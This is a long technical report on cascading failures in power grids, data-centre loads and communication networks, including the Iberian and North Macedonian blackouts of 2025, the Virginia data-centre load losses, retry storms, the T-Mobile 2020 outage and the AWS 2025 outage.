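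Correct settings would not have removed the danger entirely. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while Portugal's upper limit was 420 kV. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The margin between the highest permitted grid voltage and the voltage at which generators were allowed to disconnect was therefore zero for some generators and 5 kV for the others.

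The official incident scale would not have recorded the overvoltage in Spain as a violation in its own right. The voltage stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, and the scale counts only episodes longer than 30 seconds, according to a section of the final report that the blog Gruizlegal (2026) reproduces. A 30-second threshold suits a slow drift in voltage, but relays can bring down a grid in much less time.

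Plants still need overvoltage relays to disconnect them when voltage rises too far, because high voltage destroys insulation and electronics. A grid with burnt-out transformers takes far longer to restore than one with open breakers. The simulated grid survived without these relays, but the simulation did not account for equipment damage.

### Voltage control that came too late or was missing

The same events are also an argument for more automation. Switching shunt reactors by hand helped hold the voltage until 12:32, but the panel judged manual control too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts its reactive power continuously and automatically could have limited the voltage in that time.

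Most of the renewable plants gave no such response, because they ran at a fixed power factor. Conventional generators did respond, but several matched their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time that morning. The rules did not specify how fast they had to react and set no financial penalty for falling short. The operator assessed the service afterwards from one sample every five minutes, so the entire rise and collapse could fall between two measurements.

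In its June 2025 account, the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) emphasizes the generators' role. It says that its reactors and capacitors worked correctly, and that such static equipment cannot replace the dynamic voltage control that generators are obliged to provide. The point about static equipment is sound, because a reactor is either on or off and cannot follow a rapidly changing voltage. But Red Eléctrica switched the reactors by hand, and the panel lists manual switching among the causes, alongside the generators' performance. The panel recommends that generators control voltage actively wherever possible and that operators automate their reactors.

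Faster control helps only if it corrects the voltage before the relays trip. An overvoltage relay with a delay starts a timer when the voltage crosses its threshold and trips if the voltage is still too high when the timer runs out. *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) calculates how much fast reactive power a grid must hold in reserve to bring the voltage down in time. In one simulation on a standard test grid, the loss of a large customer pushed the voltage at a plant above the threshold of its relay, which had a delay of 0.16 seconds. Without a response, that plant and nine others tripped. When the plants absorbed an extra 48 MVAr, the relay reset after 0.13 seconds, 28 milliseconds before it would have tripped, and all ten stayed connected.

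When relays waited only 50 milliseconds before acting, 300 MVAr of reserve from the fastest devices on the same grid still left one case unprotected. If a relay acts before any control can respond, no amount of reserve helps, and the only remedies are to lengthen the relay's delay or to avoid the dangerous state beforehand. Many relays also reset only when the voltage has fallen some way below the threshold. Albustami and colleagues find that a 2% gap between the threshold and the reset voltage can change the required reserve as much as the delay does.

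An operator also needs to know the voltage that each relay measures, which can differ from the grid voltage. When the Granada transformer's relay acted, for example, the grid voltage looked acceptable. In tests on four other simulated grids, Albustami and Taha could certify 110 of 185 possible events as safe from further trips using measurements at the plants, but none using measurements from the transmission side alone.

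The missing voltage control looks like the more basic of the two failings. In the simulation, when plants adjusted their reactive power to the voltage, it never rose high enough for their relay settings to matter. Better relay settings would only have allowed more time for something else to bring the voltage down. ENTSO-E's list of causes contains fixed rules, manual decisions and gaps in control, but no learned controller.

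### North Macedonia, three weeks later

High voltage caused a second European blackout on 18 May 2025, this one developing over hours. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026) traces it to low demand overnight, when lightly loaded lines pushed the 400 kV grid above its 420 kV limit. Overvoltage relays protected the transformers that connect this grid to the 110 kV network, which supplies all of North Macedonia's customers.

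Two of these transformers tripped at 02:26. Staff reconnected them at 02:49 and 02:52, but the voltage was still too high. One tripped again after 10 minutes and the other after 42, and attempts to reconnect them failed. At 04:59 the 110 kV network separated completely from the 400 kV grid above it and went dark, losing about 485 MW of demand. That was about 79% of the national total, according to ENTSO-E's *18 May blackout in North Macedonia* (2025). The 400 kV grid stayed live. Staff finished restoring the system at 07:47.

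In Spain, each trip raised the voltage at the next plant. Before the first trip in North Macedonia, voltage was already high across the region, and neighbouring countries measured it too. The transformers may therefore have tripped mainly because they were all exposed to high voltage, and less because one trip caused the next. Fitting a branching model to the sequence of trips could not distinguish between these explanations.

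Both grids had passed the standard check on power flows. In North Macedonia, the forecast also showed every 400 kV node above its voltage limit. The operator, MEPSO, already knew that voltages ran high on spring and autumn nights, and had adjusted the transformers' relay settings and taken one line out of service. Staff had more than two and a half hours between the first trip and the blackout, so slow human reactions cannot be the main explanation. Reconnecting a transformer did not reduce the excess reactive power.

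During the restoration, reactive power was still flowing in from Serbia and Kosovo. Staff disconnected a 400 kV line to each, and the voltage fell far enough to reconnect the transformers. The same step might have helped earlier in the night, but it would have left the country with fewer links to its neighbours if something else had failed.

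## Reactions that cross between networks and their customers

In Spain, power plants that disconnected themselves pushed up the voltage for the plants that remained. Large customers can have a similar effect, because the grid has too much power when they suddenly stop drawing it. Many data centres have automatic controllers that switch them to backup power when the grid's voltage leaves a set range. The owners choose the settings, and grid operators often don't know them. In Virginia, groups of data centres have disconnected from the grid at almost the same time at least three times since July 2024. The group that disconnected in July 2026 had been drawing about two and a half times as much power as the group in 2024.

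### How six voltage dips removed 1,500 MW

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that diverts surges into the ground, failed on a 230 kV line and short-circuited it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, describes what followed in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Relays disconnected the line, and its controls then tried to reconnect it, as they normally do, because many faults are brief. This fault was permanent, so every attempt reconnected the short circuit and pulled the voltage down again.

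The two ends of the line each made three attempts, the first at the same time and the other two separately, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds.

| Dip | Cause | Seconds after the first dip | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The arrester fails | 0 | 42 milliseconds |
| 2 | Both ends reclose together | 0.5 | 66 milliseconds |
| 3 | One end recloses | 15.9 | 58 milliseconds |
| 4 | The other end recloses | 21.3 | 50 milliseconds |
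| 5 | The first end tries again | 76.2 | 66 milliseconds |
| 6 | The other end tries again | 81.7 | 59 milliseconds |

During the dips, the voltage fell to between 25 and 40% of normal, which is too low for computers even for 50 milliseconds. NERC reports in *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) that data centres design their equipment around the ITIC curve, an industry guideline under which computers need to survive a complete loss of voltage for only 20 milliseconds.

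Data centres use uninterruptible power supplies, which take over the moment the grid's voltage drops. Most run on batteries and return the computers to the grid once the voltage recovers, so the grid loses the demand only briefly. Others use a heavy flywheel that keeps generating power while a diesel engine starts. Staff usually have to switch these back to the grid by hand.

Some of the data centres also had a scheme that counted dips. Typically, a third dip within a minute moves the site to backup power and keeps it there until someone reconnects it. This is a reasonable precaution for a single building, because repeated dips may mean its supply is about to fail. On 10 July the first three dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss of demand was about 1,500 MW.

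The grid's frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above normal because less power was flowing through the lines, so control-room staff disconnected capacitor banks to lower it. NERC judged that neither rise threatened the grid.

Every automatic device worked as its owner had set it to. The relays cleared each fault in less than 70 milliseconds, the line reclosed on schedule, and the backup systems kept the computers running. But nobody had coordinated the reclosing schedule with the counters, so three quick attempts that the line's owner considered routine produced three dips that the data centres treated as a sign of a failing supply.

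A different reclosing schedule could have avoided most of the loss. The third and fifth dips were 60.4 seconds apart, so the last round of attempts could not have triggered a counter set to three dips in a minute. If the middle round had also waited more than a minute, the count would never have reached three. However, restoring the line after faults that outlast the first attempt would then take longer. NERC advises operators to consider this kind of load loss when they set up reclosing.

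The loss was also hard to foresee with an ordinary N-1 study. According to Bauer, it was spread over 25 to 30 substations and about 60 connections, each of which lost between 2 and 85 MW. A study that modelled the data centres as ordinary customers would have simulated the loss of the faulted line with all 60 still connected.

### The larger event of July 2026

A similar event on 17 February 2025 also removed about 1,500 MW, according to *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* on PJM Inside Lines, the grid operator's news site. The largest such event so far came on 22 July 2026. PJM and Dominion Energy, which owns the local grid, presented preliminary findings two weeks later in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026).

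At 07:56:09 a wire on a 230 kV line pulled out of its metal sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. Relays cleared the fault within three AC cycles, and attempts to reclose the line began. Later attempts came about 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the fault, almost exactly the same schedule as in 2024.

About 2,970 MW of data-centre demand left the grid 24 seconds after the fault, just after the fourth dip. Another 1,099 MW left at 07:57:40. Together these make 4,069 MW, but Dominion measured a fall in demand of 3,869 MW, or 22%, in its area. PJM first put the loss at about 3,800 MW and later at nearly 3,900 MW.

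The frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM's area control error, the measure of imbalance that guides automatic generation control, went from −246 to +3,928 MW, meaning PJM was producing far too much power. PJM cut generation and brought the error back within its limit in nine minutes; the standard allows 30. Some capacitor banks disconnected automatically because of the high voltage, and staff took further steps to lower it. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour, much sooner than in 2024.

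The dips alone can explain the first loss, because all the data centres were exposed to them. PJM attributes the second loss to the first, because the voltage rose when the first group left the grid, and the high voltage made more sites switch to backup power. If so, this was a cascade driven by rising voltage, like the one in Spain. But the line's final reclosing attempts came only 10 to 15 seconds before the second loss, so the dips they caused may have contributed. It is unclear from the presentation whether dip-counting schemes operated, although the timing of the first loss would fit them.

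In August, PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, but in November, when it asked FERC to approve new rules, it wrote that such events had "posed serious threats" (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026). Both statements can be true. The eastern interconnection is so large that losing almost 4,000 MW of demand moved its frequency by less than a tenth of a hertz. But PJM expects up to 30,000 MW of new large computing sites by 2030, on top of about 10,000 MW today, and a fault near a much larger group of data centres could remove more demand than PJM can offset in time.

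Demand can also cause trouble when it returns, because if thousands of megawatts come back at once, generators that have just reduced their output must raise it again. NERC therefore wants operators to agree with large customers on how quickly they may reconnect. PJM's emergency orders for data centres to use their backup generators during shortages depend on the same equipment, but in that case staff decide when to switch.

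### NERC's Level 3 alert

On 4 May 2026, before the largest event, NERC issued its highest-level alert about data centres and cryptocurrency mines, which it calls computational loads. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "essential actions".

| Action | Who should take it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
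| 1. Modelling | Grid planners and line owners | Collect data on each site, including its backup-power settings, how fast its demand can change and when it reconnects |
| 2. Studies | Grid planners | Find how much computing load an area can take before it becomes unstable, and which faults could make many sites leave together |
| 3. Reassessment | Planning coordinators | Review the studies when a site grows, changes its settings or takes on a very different use |
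| 4. Commissioning | Line owners | Test each new site and check its model against the equipment actually built |
| 5. Protection | Grid planners and line owners | Prevent routine faults from cutting off computing sites, and work with customers to improve ride-through |
| 6. Recording | Line owners | Record how sites respond to disturbances and share the data |
| 7. Communication | Control rooms | Set up direct contact with sites and send them instructions |

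The fifth action sets a firm goal that no routine fault should cut off supply to a data centre, but it is weaker on reductions that customers start themselves, which made up all of the loss in 2024. The goal does not cover these reductions, and the action calls only for line owners to coordinate improvements with their customers "where possible". The second action does cover them, because planners must include customers' own disconnections when they study what a fault could remove.

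NERC recommends that commissioning tests cover a site at full load, at no load and in each of its electrical control modes. Where possible, line owners should also raise and lower the voltage by at least 10% while the computers are running, which they can do by changing a setting on the site's transformer. Before energising the site, they should work through a checklist with the customer that covers circuit breakers, protection settings and remote measurements. They should also warn the owners of nearby power stations about planned tests.

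These tests would reveal a site that disconnects after a small change in voltage. They might not reveal one that disconnects after counting repeated dips, because the tests make a single 10% change and the counter responds to three dips below half the normal voltage within a minute. To find the counter, line owners would have to check the settings they collect under the first action or simulate repeated dips with special equipment.

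The alert also has little legal force. The companies that received it had to acknowledge it by 11 May and answer a questionnaire by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for not taking the actions. One permitted answer is "No, and we have no plans to modify our requirements". NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that companies "must implement" the actions, which contradicts the alert. The alert went only to grid companies, because data centres were not yet subject to NERC's standards.

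NERC will combine the August answers into an anonymised report for FERC. It found from the answers to its previous alert, issued in September 2025, that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for the risks from computing sites. The new questionnaire asks companies whether they already take most of the actions and, if not, in which year they plan to start, so it measures intentions better than results.

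### The data-centre operators' case

A proposed Texas rule would require large sites to stay connected through specified dips and rises in voltage. In comments on the rule in March 2026, the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argued that staying connected can damage equipment (Poursoltan, 2026, *NOGRR Comments*). The draft required sites to tolerate voltages 10 to 20% above normal for two seconds. The coalition wanted half a second, and warned that longer exposure could wear out power supplies, corrupt stored data and start fires. It also asked for exemptions or extra time for existing sites, whose owners had designed them to earlier standards.

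The coalition also defended dip counting. Repeated dips can come from a failing transformer or cable near the site, and a counter lets the site disconnect before the supply fails completely. The coalition argued that if the rule banned counters, owners might set their equipment to disconnect after a single severe dip, which could cause more disconnections. It proposed allowing counters that account for the grid's reclosing schedule. This is a good compromise in principle, but it works only if grid companies tell data centres the schedule.

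Shalin Savalia, an engineer who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, wrote *3 GW Off PJM, Again* for POWER Magazine in his own name. He argues that the problem in 2024 was two protection schemes that nobody had coordinated, and that no individual setting was wrong. He still wants data centres to stop using counters that keep a site off the grid for hours. PJM puts more of the blame on the sites. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said that the data centres in the July event were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early.

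Part of this disagreement is about how a site measures voltage. Grid power comes in three phases, alternating currents that peak one after another, and a short circuit often affects only one of them. Suppose one phase falls to 30% of normal and the others stay at 100%. The draft Texas rule used a measure close to the average of the three, which here would be about 77%. The coalition wanted to let sites use each phase separately, which would give 30%. Its proposed limits required a site to stay connected for half a second at 77%, but for only 20 milliseconds at 30%. The dips of 2024 lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, so the choice of measurement could determine whether a site was allowed to disconnect.

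Texas accepted some of the industry's requests. The final rule lets sites draw up to 150% of their normal maximum current during a dip, as the coalition had asked, instead of the 125% in the draft. It also lets cooling equipment disconnect in the deepest dips. The coalition had wanted to exempt sites that were operating or had approval to connect by 30 June 2026, but the rule sets the cut-off at 14 November 2025, according to the comparison of regional rules in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026).

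PJM's plan is stricter on existing sites, which caused all three Virginia events. On 16 November 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve ride-through rules for computing sites of 50 MW or more. Existing sites would have a year to comply. In the version Egan and Choi presented in September, a site could reduce its demand during a deep dip but had to return to more than 90% of its earlier level within two seconds after the voltage recovered. A battery system that switches straight back could meet this requirement, but a counter that keeps the site disconnected until someone reconnects it could not. Dominion's own rules require large sites to ride through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, which closely matches what happened in 2024.

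National standards will take longer. In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file enforceable standards for computing sites by the end of the year. The proposed standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC sent a proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The standards cover sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, whereas NERC's spring draft started at 20 MW. The higher threshold leaves out more small sites, whose combined demand can be large. The 60 connections that lost demand in 2024 averaged only 25 MW each, although one site may have several connections.

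The first standards will cover connection requirements and data for models. PJM does not expect NERC to set minimum limits for voltage and frequency ride-through until 2027.

### When two networks need each other

The grid can run without the data centres that depend on it, but power and telecommunication networks depend on each other. Radio sites and exchanges need electricity, and grid operators need communication links to read instruments, operate distant switches and speak to crews.

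*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev and colleagues, 2010) presents an influential model of how failures spread between networks that depend on each other. The model draws on a 2003 blackout in Italy in which, according to the paper, power stations and communication equipment disabled each other. It pairs each node in a power network with a node in a communication network of the same size. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected group in its own network.

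Suppose a storm destroys some power nodes. Their partners in the communication network fail, which may cut other communication nodes off from the main group. Those fail too, and so do their partners in the power network. The process repeats until a round causes no new failures.

For large networks with random links, a short equation gives the result. If *p* is the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, *k* is the average number of links per node and *S* is the share still working at the end, then

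*S* = *p*(1 − e<sup>−*kS*</sup>)².

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the surviving group in its own network. It is squared because the node and its partner both need such a link. For a single network, the equation is the same without the square.

With an average of four links per node, removing 35% of the nodes leaves about 46% of each coupled network working, and removing 39% leaves none. A single network that lost 39% of its nodes would still have about 54% working, and would keep a large connected group until it had lost 75%. Coupling also makes the collapse more sudden: the working share of a single network shrinks gradually to zero, while that of the coupled pair drops from about 31% to zero once the damage passes a threshold of just under 39%.

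This result depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that a node fails as soon as its partner does, although real radio sites have batteries and protection relays work without any messages. It also assumes that any node connected to the main group works, although a real power line can be connected and still overload. Finally, it assumes that communication never helps the grid and can only bring it down by failing.

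*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali et al., 2017) tested whether these assumptions matter. It replaced the abstract power network with one in which lines carry power and can overload. It also added a control system that used the communication network to respond to overloads during a cascade. More coupling therefore created more ways for failures to spread, but it also brought more of the grid under control. In all but the most extreme version of the model, more coupling made the grid less vulnerable.

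Their model is closer to a real grid, and it shows that whether coupling is safe depends on what equipment does when the other network fails. A distribution switch that switches to a local script when it loses contact with the control centre benefits from communication and loses little without it. A switch that only the control centre can operate is closer to Buldyrev and colleagues' assumption, at least while staff need to move it. Operators can therefore keep the links and reduce the danger by giving equipment a safe way to work alone.

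Neither model would have predicted the Virginia events. Protective equipment disconnected the data centres in response to a brief voltage dip, which left the grid with too much power. The data centres had not lost their supply in the sense that Buldyrev and colleagues mean, because the faults were brief and the rest of the grid stayed connected. A model of the risk of such disconnections needs voltages and the settings of customers' equipment, as well as a map of which systems depend on which.

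### Mobile service after the Iberian blackout

The power blackout of 28 April 2025 also caused failures in telecommunication networks. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists only electrical causes, so the grid's collapse is not itself an example of the two-way process that Buldyrev and colleagues describe.

Phones and internet connections failed more slowly than the grid. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, measured that Spain's internet traffic immediately fell by about 60% compared with the previous week, and was about 80% below normal within five hours. In Portugal, traffic fell by about half at first and by about 90% within five hours.

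The immediate fall probably came mostly from homes and offices, where routers and computers lost power at once. The further decline is consistent with radio sites running out of battery power one after another. But people also save their phone batteries in a long blackout, and some of the traffic was never mobile, so these figures can't show how long the sites lasted.

A radio site that draws 3 kilowatts can run for four hours on a 12 kilowatt-hour battery. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored shortly after midnight, almost 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at about 4 a.m. A site with only that battery would have shut down in the afternoon unless its area was among the first to get power back. A diesel generator can run for as long as crews can deliver fuel, but fitting one at every small site would be expensive.

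Automatic responses in the mobile network can shorten battery life further. When a site fails, its phones try to connect to the remaining sites, which become busier. A program that compensates for failed cells may also increase the transmitting power of neighbouring sites. If this raises the draw of the site in the example from 3 to 4 kilowatts, its battery lasts three hours instead of four. A response that suits a single broken site can therefore be wrong in a national blackout, when saving power matters more than filling every gap in coverage. If the site switched off its faster data services and drew only 1.5 kilowatts, it could carry calls and text messages for eight hours.

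### Restoring a grid without phones

Communication matters more after a grid collapse than during one. The Iberian collapse took seconds, which left no time to coordinate by phone, but restoration takes hours and needs constant coordination. Staff first start power stations that need no outside supply, then energise lines and reconnect customers in small blocks. Each step can upset the frequency or voltage of the small section already running, so the control centre has to agree each one with the power stations and local grid companies.

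A lost communication link can slow restoration considerably. If the control centre can't read a substation's instruments or operate its switches, it has to send a crew, which also needs a way to report back. A long restoration drains more batteries, which can cut more links and slow the work further. The two-way dependence in Buldyrev and colleagues' model is realistic here, although it works over hours and prolongs an existing blackout.

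European rules on backup power are meant to break this loop. Regulation 2017/2196, the EU's code for grid emergencies and restoration, requires grid operators and the main power stations involved to have voice systems that can work for at least 24 hours without outside electricity. That would have been long enough for the whole Iberian restoration. The requirement doesn't cover the public mobile network, which repair crews and customers may still depend on. Grid operators can help by restoring power early to telephone exchanges and the core sites of mobile networks, if they know in advance which substations supply those sites.

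## Cascades inside communication networks

When the core of a mobile network comes back after a failure, many phones may have to register at once. Those that get no response try again, and the repeated requests, called a retry storm, can keep the core overloaded long after engineers have fixed the original fault.

### How a retry storm outlasts the fault

Suppose a core can handle 1,000 registrations a second and normally receives 600. A fault stops it for ten minutes, so 360,000 devices are waiting when it returns. If each device sent one request and waited for a reply, the core could clear the backlog in 15 minutes with its spare capacity of 400 registrations a second.

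Instead, each device tries again every 30 seconds. Together they make 12,000 attempts a second on top of the usual 600. The core has to refuse most of them, which also takes work. If a refusal takes a tenth of the capacity of a registration, refusing all 12,600 attempts would take as much as 1,260 registrations. That is more than the core has, so it completes almost no registrations. Meanwhile, another 600 devices join the backlog every second and start retrying.

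With the same assumptions, a slightly shorter interruption can end very differently.

| Length of the interruption | Devices waiting | Attempts per second afterwards | Registrations completed per second | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 108,000 | 4,200 | 644 | Shrinks slowly |
| 3 minutes 20 seconds | 120,000 | 4,600 | 600 | Stays the same |
| 4 minutes | 144,000 | 5,400 | 511 | Grows |
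| 10 minutes | 360,000 | 12,600 | Almost none | Grows |

Staff who had seen the network recover by itself from a three-minute interruption would have little reason to expect that they would need to intervene after a four-minute one. After a ten-minute interruption, the backlog would shrink only if the core could handle more than 1,800 registrations a second, three times its normal load. With less capacity, staff would have to block most of the devices for a while or make them retry less often.

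Retries are popular because a request that fails from a momentary glitch often succeeds the second time, which lowers the daily error rate. Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, warns that a team that judges its system by this rate may keep adding retries, making a small outage more likely to turn into a retry storm. The daily figures also give little warning. According to *RetryGuard* (2025), which analyses retries in cloud applications, the retry rate rises very steeply when demand reaches capacity.

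### Failures that sustain themselves

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named the wider class of failures that includes retry storms. In a metastable failure, a temporary event pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own reactions keep it there after the event ends.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports to find out how common these failures are (*Metastable Failures in the Wild*, 2022). They identified 21 cases and added one from inside Twitter. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were of this type. Retries sustained more than half of the cases, and engineers' errors or hidden software bugs set off about 45% of them. Operators recovered from more than half by reducing the load, for example by refusing requests. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours. The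 percentages are rough because the reports varied in detail and the researchers had to judge whether some cases belonged on the list.

They also explain why companies run systems in a state where this can happen. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the company can serve 3,000 a second with the same database, which is much cheaper than buying a larger one. But if the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests a second go to the database. The cache refills only as the database produces answers, so the overload also delays the cache's recovery.

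A system can be vulnerable even when it normally runs well below its limit. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could handle ten requests a second and normally received five. Clients gave up on a request after five seconds and retried up to five times. The simulation raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to five. The server recovered when its queue had room for only 35 requests, but with room for 150 it was still stuck when the simulation ended 30 minutes later.

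Most of this difference arises because clients wait 5 seconds for a reply. A full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to clear, while a full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds. The longer queue made the server much less useful after a surge, although an engineer might have chosen it to refuse fewer requests.

A modest cut in demand can break the cycle. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a similar server that received 9.5 requests a second and could handle 10. After a 200-second surge, its queue stayed full for at least another 600 seconds. When they reduced requests to 8 a second, the server recovered quickly.

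Researchers disagree about whether overload defines these failures. Isaacs and colleagues define them as a self-sustaining form of congestive collapse, in which a system completes almost nothing because it is busy with work that times out. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that overload is only a symptom of an underlying fault, a cycle of components in which each one's attempt to return to a good state pushes the next away from its own. In a retry storm, for example, clients resend requests to get an answer, which lengthens the server's queue. The server works through the queue in order, so it answers old copies while new requests time out.

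They prove that, in systems that fit their definitions, a metastable failure can't happen without such a cycle. But a system with such a cycle can still recover if the helpful actions come first. In their model of a retry storm, a server that puts new requests ahead of repeated ones recovers, even though the clients still retry.

This broader definition seems more useful, because it includes failures that a search for overload would miss. In one incident that Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite, the air conditioning failed in a computer room and a server overheated. A temperature controller put the server to sleep to cool it. Because the server was then idle, the load balancer sent it more work, which heated it again. The weakness of the approach is that engineers have to know which components affect one another, and few would have included room temperature in their model of a load balancer.

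### T-Mobile, 15 June 2020

The FCC's *June 15, 2020 T-Mobile Network Outage Report* (2020) reconstructs how T-Mobile's American network lost much of its voice and text service for more than 12 hours after one fibre link failed for 12 minutes.

T-Mobile was installing new routers in the southeast, in a network that used link-state routing. Engineers meant to give the links to a standby router high costs, so that it would carry traffic only if something else failed. While doing this, they mistakenly set low costs on the links to a different router, which made it the preferred detour even though it could not handle the signalling messages that set up calls. As in the earlier example of an engineer who enters 2 instead of 20, the mistake had no visible effect while the main path worked, and T-Mobile had no check that would catch it.

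The fibre link failed at 12:33 p.m. Eastern time. Signalling traffic went to the unsuitable router, which could not pass it on, and the Atlanta market lost its connection to the rest of the 4G network. The link recovered at 12:45 p.m. without intervention.

By then, phones around Atlanta had begun trying to register over Wi-Fi. The registration system recorded which server each phone had last used. If that server was busy, the system should have tried another, but a software error prevented this, and it kept sending the phones back to servers that the isolation had made unreachable. The error had been in the network for months, but the FCC thinks it had probably caused no trouble because no market had been isolated in that time. When the link came back, the phones tried to register over 4G instead, which added to the congestion.

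T-Mobile's engineers saw that service was still failing and concluded that a link that had failed earlier was still causing the trouble. They shut it down to move traffic elsewhere. Because the routing weights were still wrong, the shutdown isolated Atlanta again and caused another registration storm.

The engineers recognised their mistake almost immediately but couldn't undo it, because their remote management tools depended on the paths they had just disabled. It took an hour to reach the equipment on site and restore the link. Phones then made another wave of attempts, and the software error was still there.

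T-Mobile's design had so far kept the registration storm inside the Atlanta region, but traffic meant for Atlanta's registration system now went to other regions. Overload controls on the registration servers also passed excess signalling to servers elsewhere. This would have been a sensible way to relieve one busy server, but here the extra signalling came from phones that could not register, so passing it on spread the congestion. Around 3 p.m., registrations began to fail across the country.

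Phones that could not register for 4G calls fell back to the older 3G and 2G networks after ten seconds, and those networks became congested too. When calls on them failed, the servers that chose a route for each call still held resources for calls that had already ended. Many emergency calls also failed because they needed those servers, even though they did not need registration.

To stop the storm, T-Mobile cut the number of retries its registration servers allowed, added servers and asked a wholesale company to block incoming calls. It also restarted or replaced some of the call-routing servers and turned off the overload controls that were spreading the congestion. Service returned to normal at 12:46 a.m. T-Mobile later gave engineers a separate channel for managing the affected router when its normal paths are down.

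The size of the outage depends on whether one counts completed calls or failed attempts. T-Mobile reported that it completed 18% fewer calls than on the previous Monday, while the FCC estimated that at least 41% of attempted calls failed. Both figures can be right, because a caller may try several times before getting through. If everyone gets through on the third attempt, the number of completed calls doesn't fall, but two thirds of the attempts fail. The FCC's figure is incomplete, because the network did not record many of the attempts that failed early.

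At least 23,621 emergency calls failed, 17.5% of those that reached T-Mobile's network. At 2:41 p.m., the company began telling emergency call centres that such calls were still going through, and it sent no correction until the outage ended.

The FCC found that calls were most severely affected after the engineers shut the link. Their guess that the link was at fault was reasonable, since a link had failed and service had not recovered, but in a metastable failure the event that started the trouble may no longer be sustaining it. Staff who do not know this may work on the wrong part of the network.

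### AWS, October 2025

The disruption at AWS on 19 and 20 October 2025 (Pacific time) took place in a cloud network, but it involved the kinds of automatic controllers that telecommunication operators use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes in unusual detail how these controllers interfered with one another. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours in the Northern Virginia region and had several stages.

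| Time | What went wrong | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. to 2:25 a.m. | Programs could not find the address of DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services use | Repaired the address records by hand |
| 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | The system that manages physical servers collapsed under its backlog | Limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system |
| 6:21 to 10:36 a.m. | New virtual machines received their network settings late | Reduced the load until the backlog cleared |
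| 5:30 to 9:36 a.m. | Health checks removed working capacity | Switched off automatic failover |

The trouble began in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. One program, the Planner, regularly produced plans listing which load balancers should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Another program, the Enactor, put these plans into effect. AWS ran three copies of the Enactor in separate locations so that the work would continue if one failed.

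With invented plan numbers, the sequence went like this:

1. Enactor A picked up plan 100, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and started to apply it. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept producing plans. Enactor B picked up plan 130 and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced plan 130 with plan 100. Its check was out of date by then, but it did not repeat it.
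4. Enactor B started its usual clean-up, which deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied. It deleted plan 100, which was now live.

All the numerical addresses for DynamoDB's main regional name disappeared at once. The deletion left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying a new plan, so the automation could not reverse the error it had caused. Engineers identified the DNS records as the source of the outage within 50 minutes and restored them by 2:25 a.m.

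Checking that a plan is new, applying it and deleting old plans are each reasonable on their own, and running three copies protects against the failure of one. The danger came from the time between the check and the action. If Enactor A had checked again just before each change, or if the clean-up had refused to delete a plan in use, the chain would have stopped there. AWS turned off both programs worldwide and said it would fix the error and add protection against incorrect plans before using them again.

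After DynamoDB was repaired, the separate system that managed the physical servers running customers' virtual machines became overloaded. This system kept a lease on each server, a temporary record that it had to renew every few minutes using DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage. At 2:25 a.m. the system began to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out. It put each failed attempt back in the queue and went into congestive collapse.

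AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies before limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines at 4:14 a.m. The restarts helped by clearing stale work from the queues. Virtual machines already running kept working, but customers could not start new ones.

The delay had created another backlog, of network settings for new virtual machines. Load balancers began to use some of these machines before their settings had arrived, so the machines failed health checks although nothing was wrong with them. The load balancers removed machines that failed and put them back if a later check succeeded. This constant switching added to the health-check system's work and slowed it down. The delayed checks then triggered automatic failover between data-centre locations, which took more capacity out of service.

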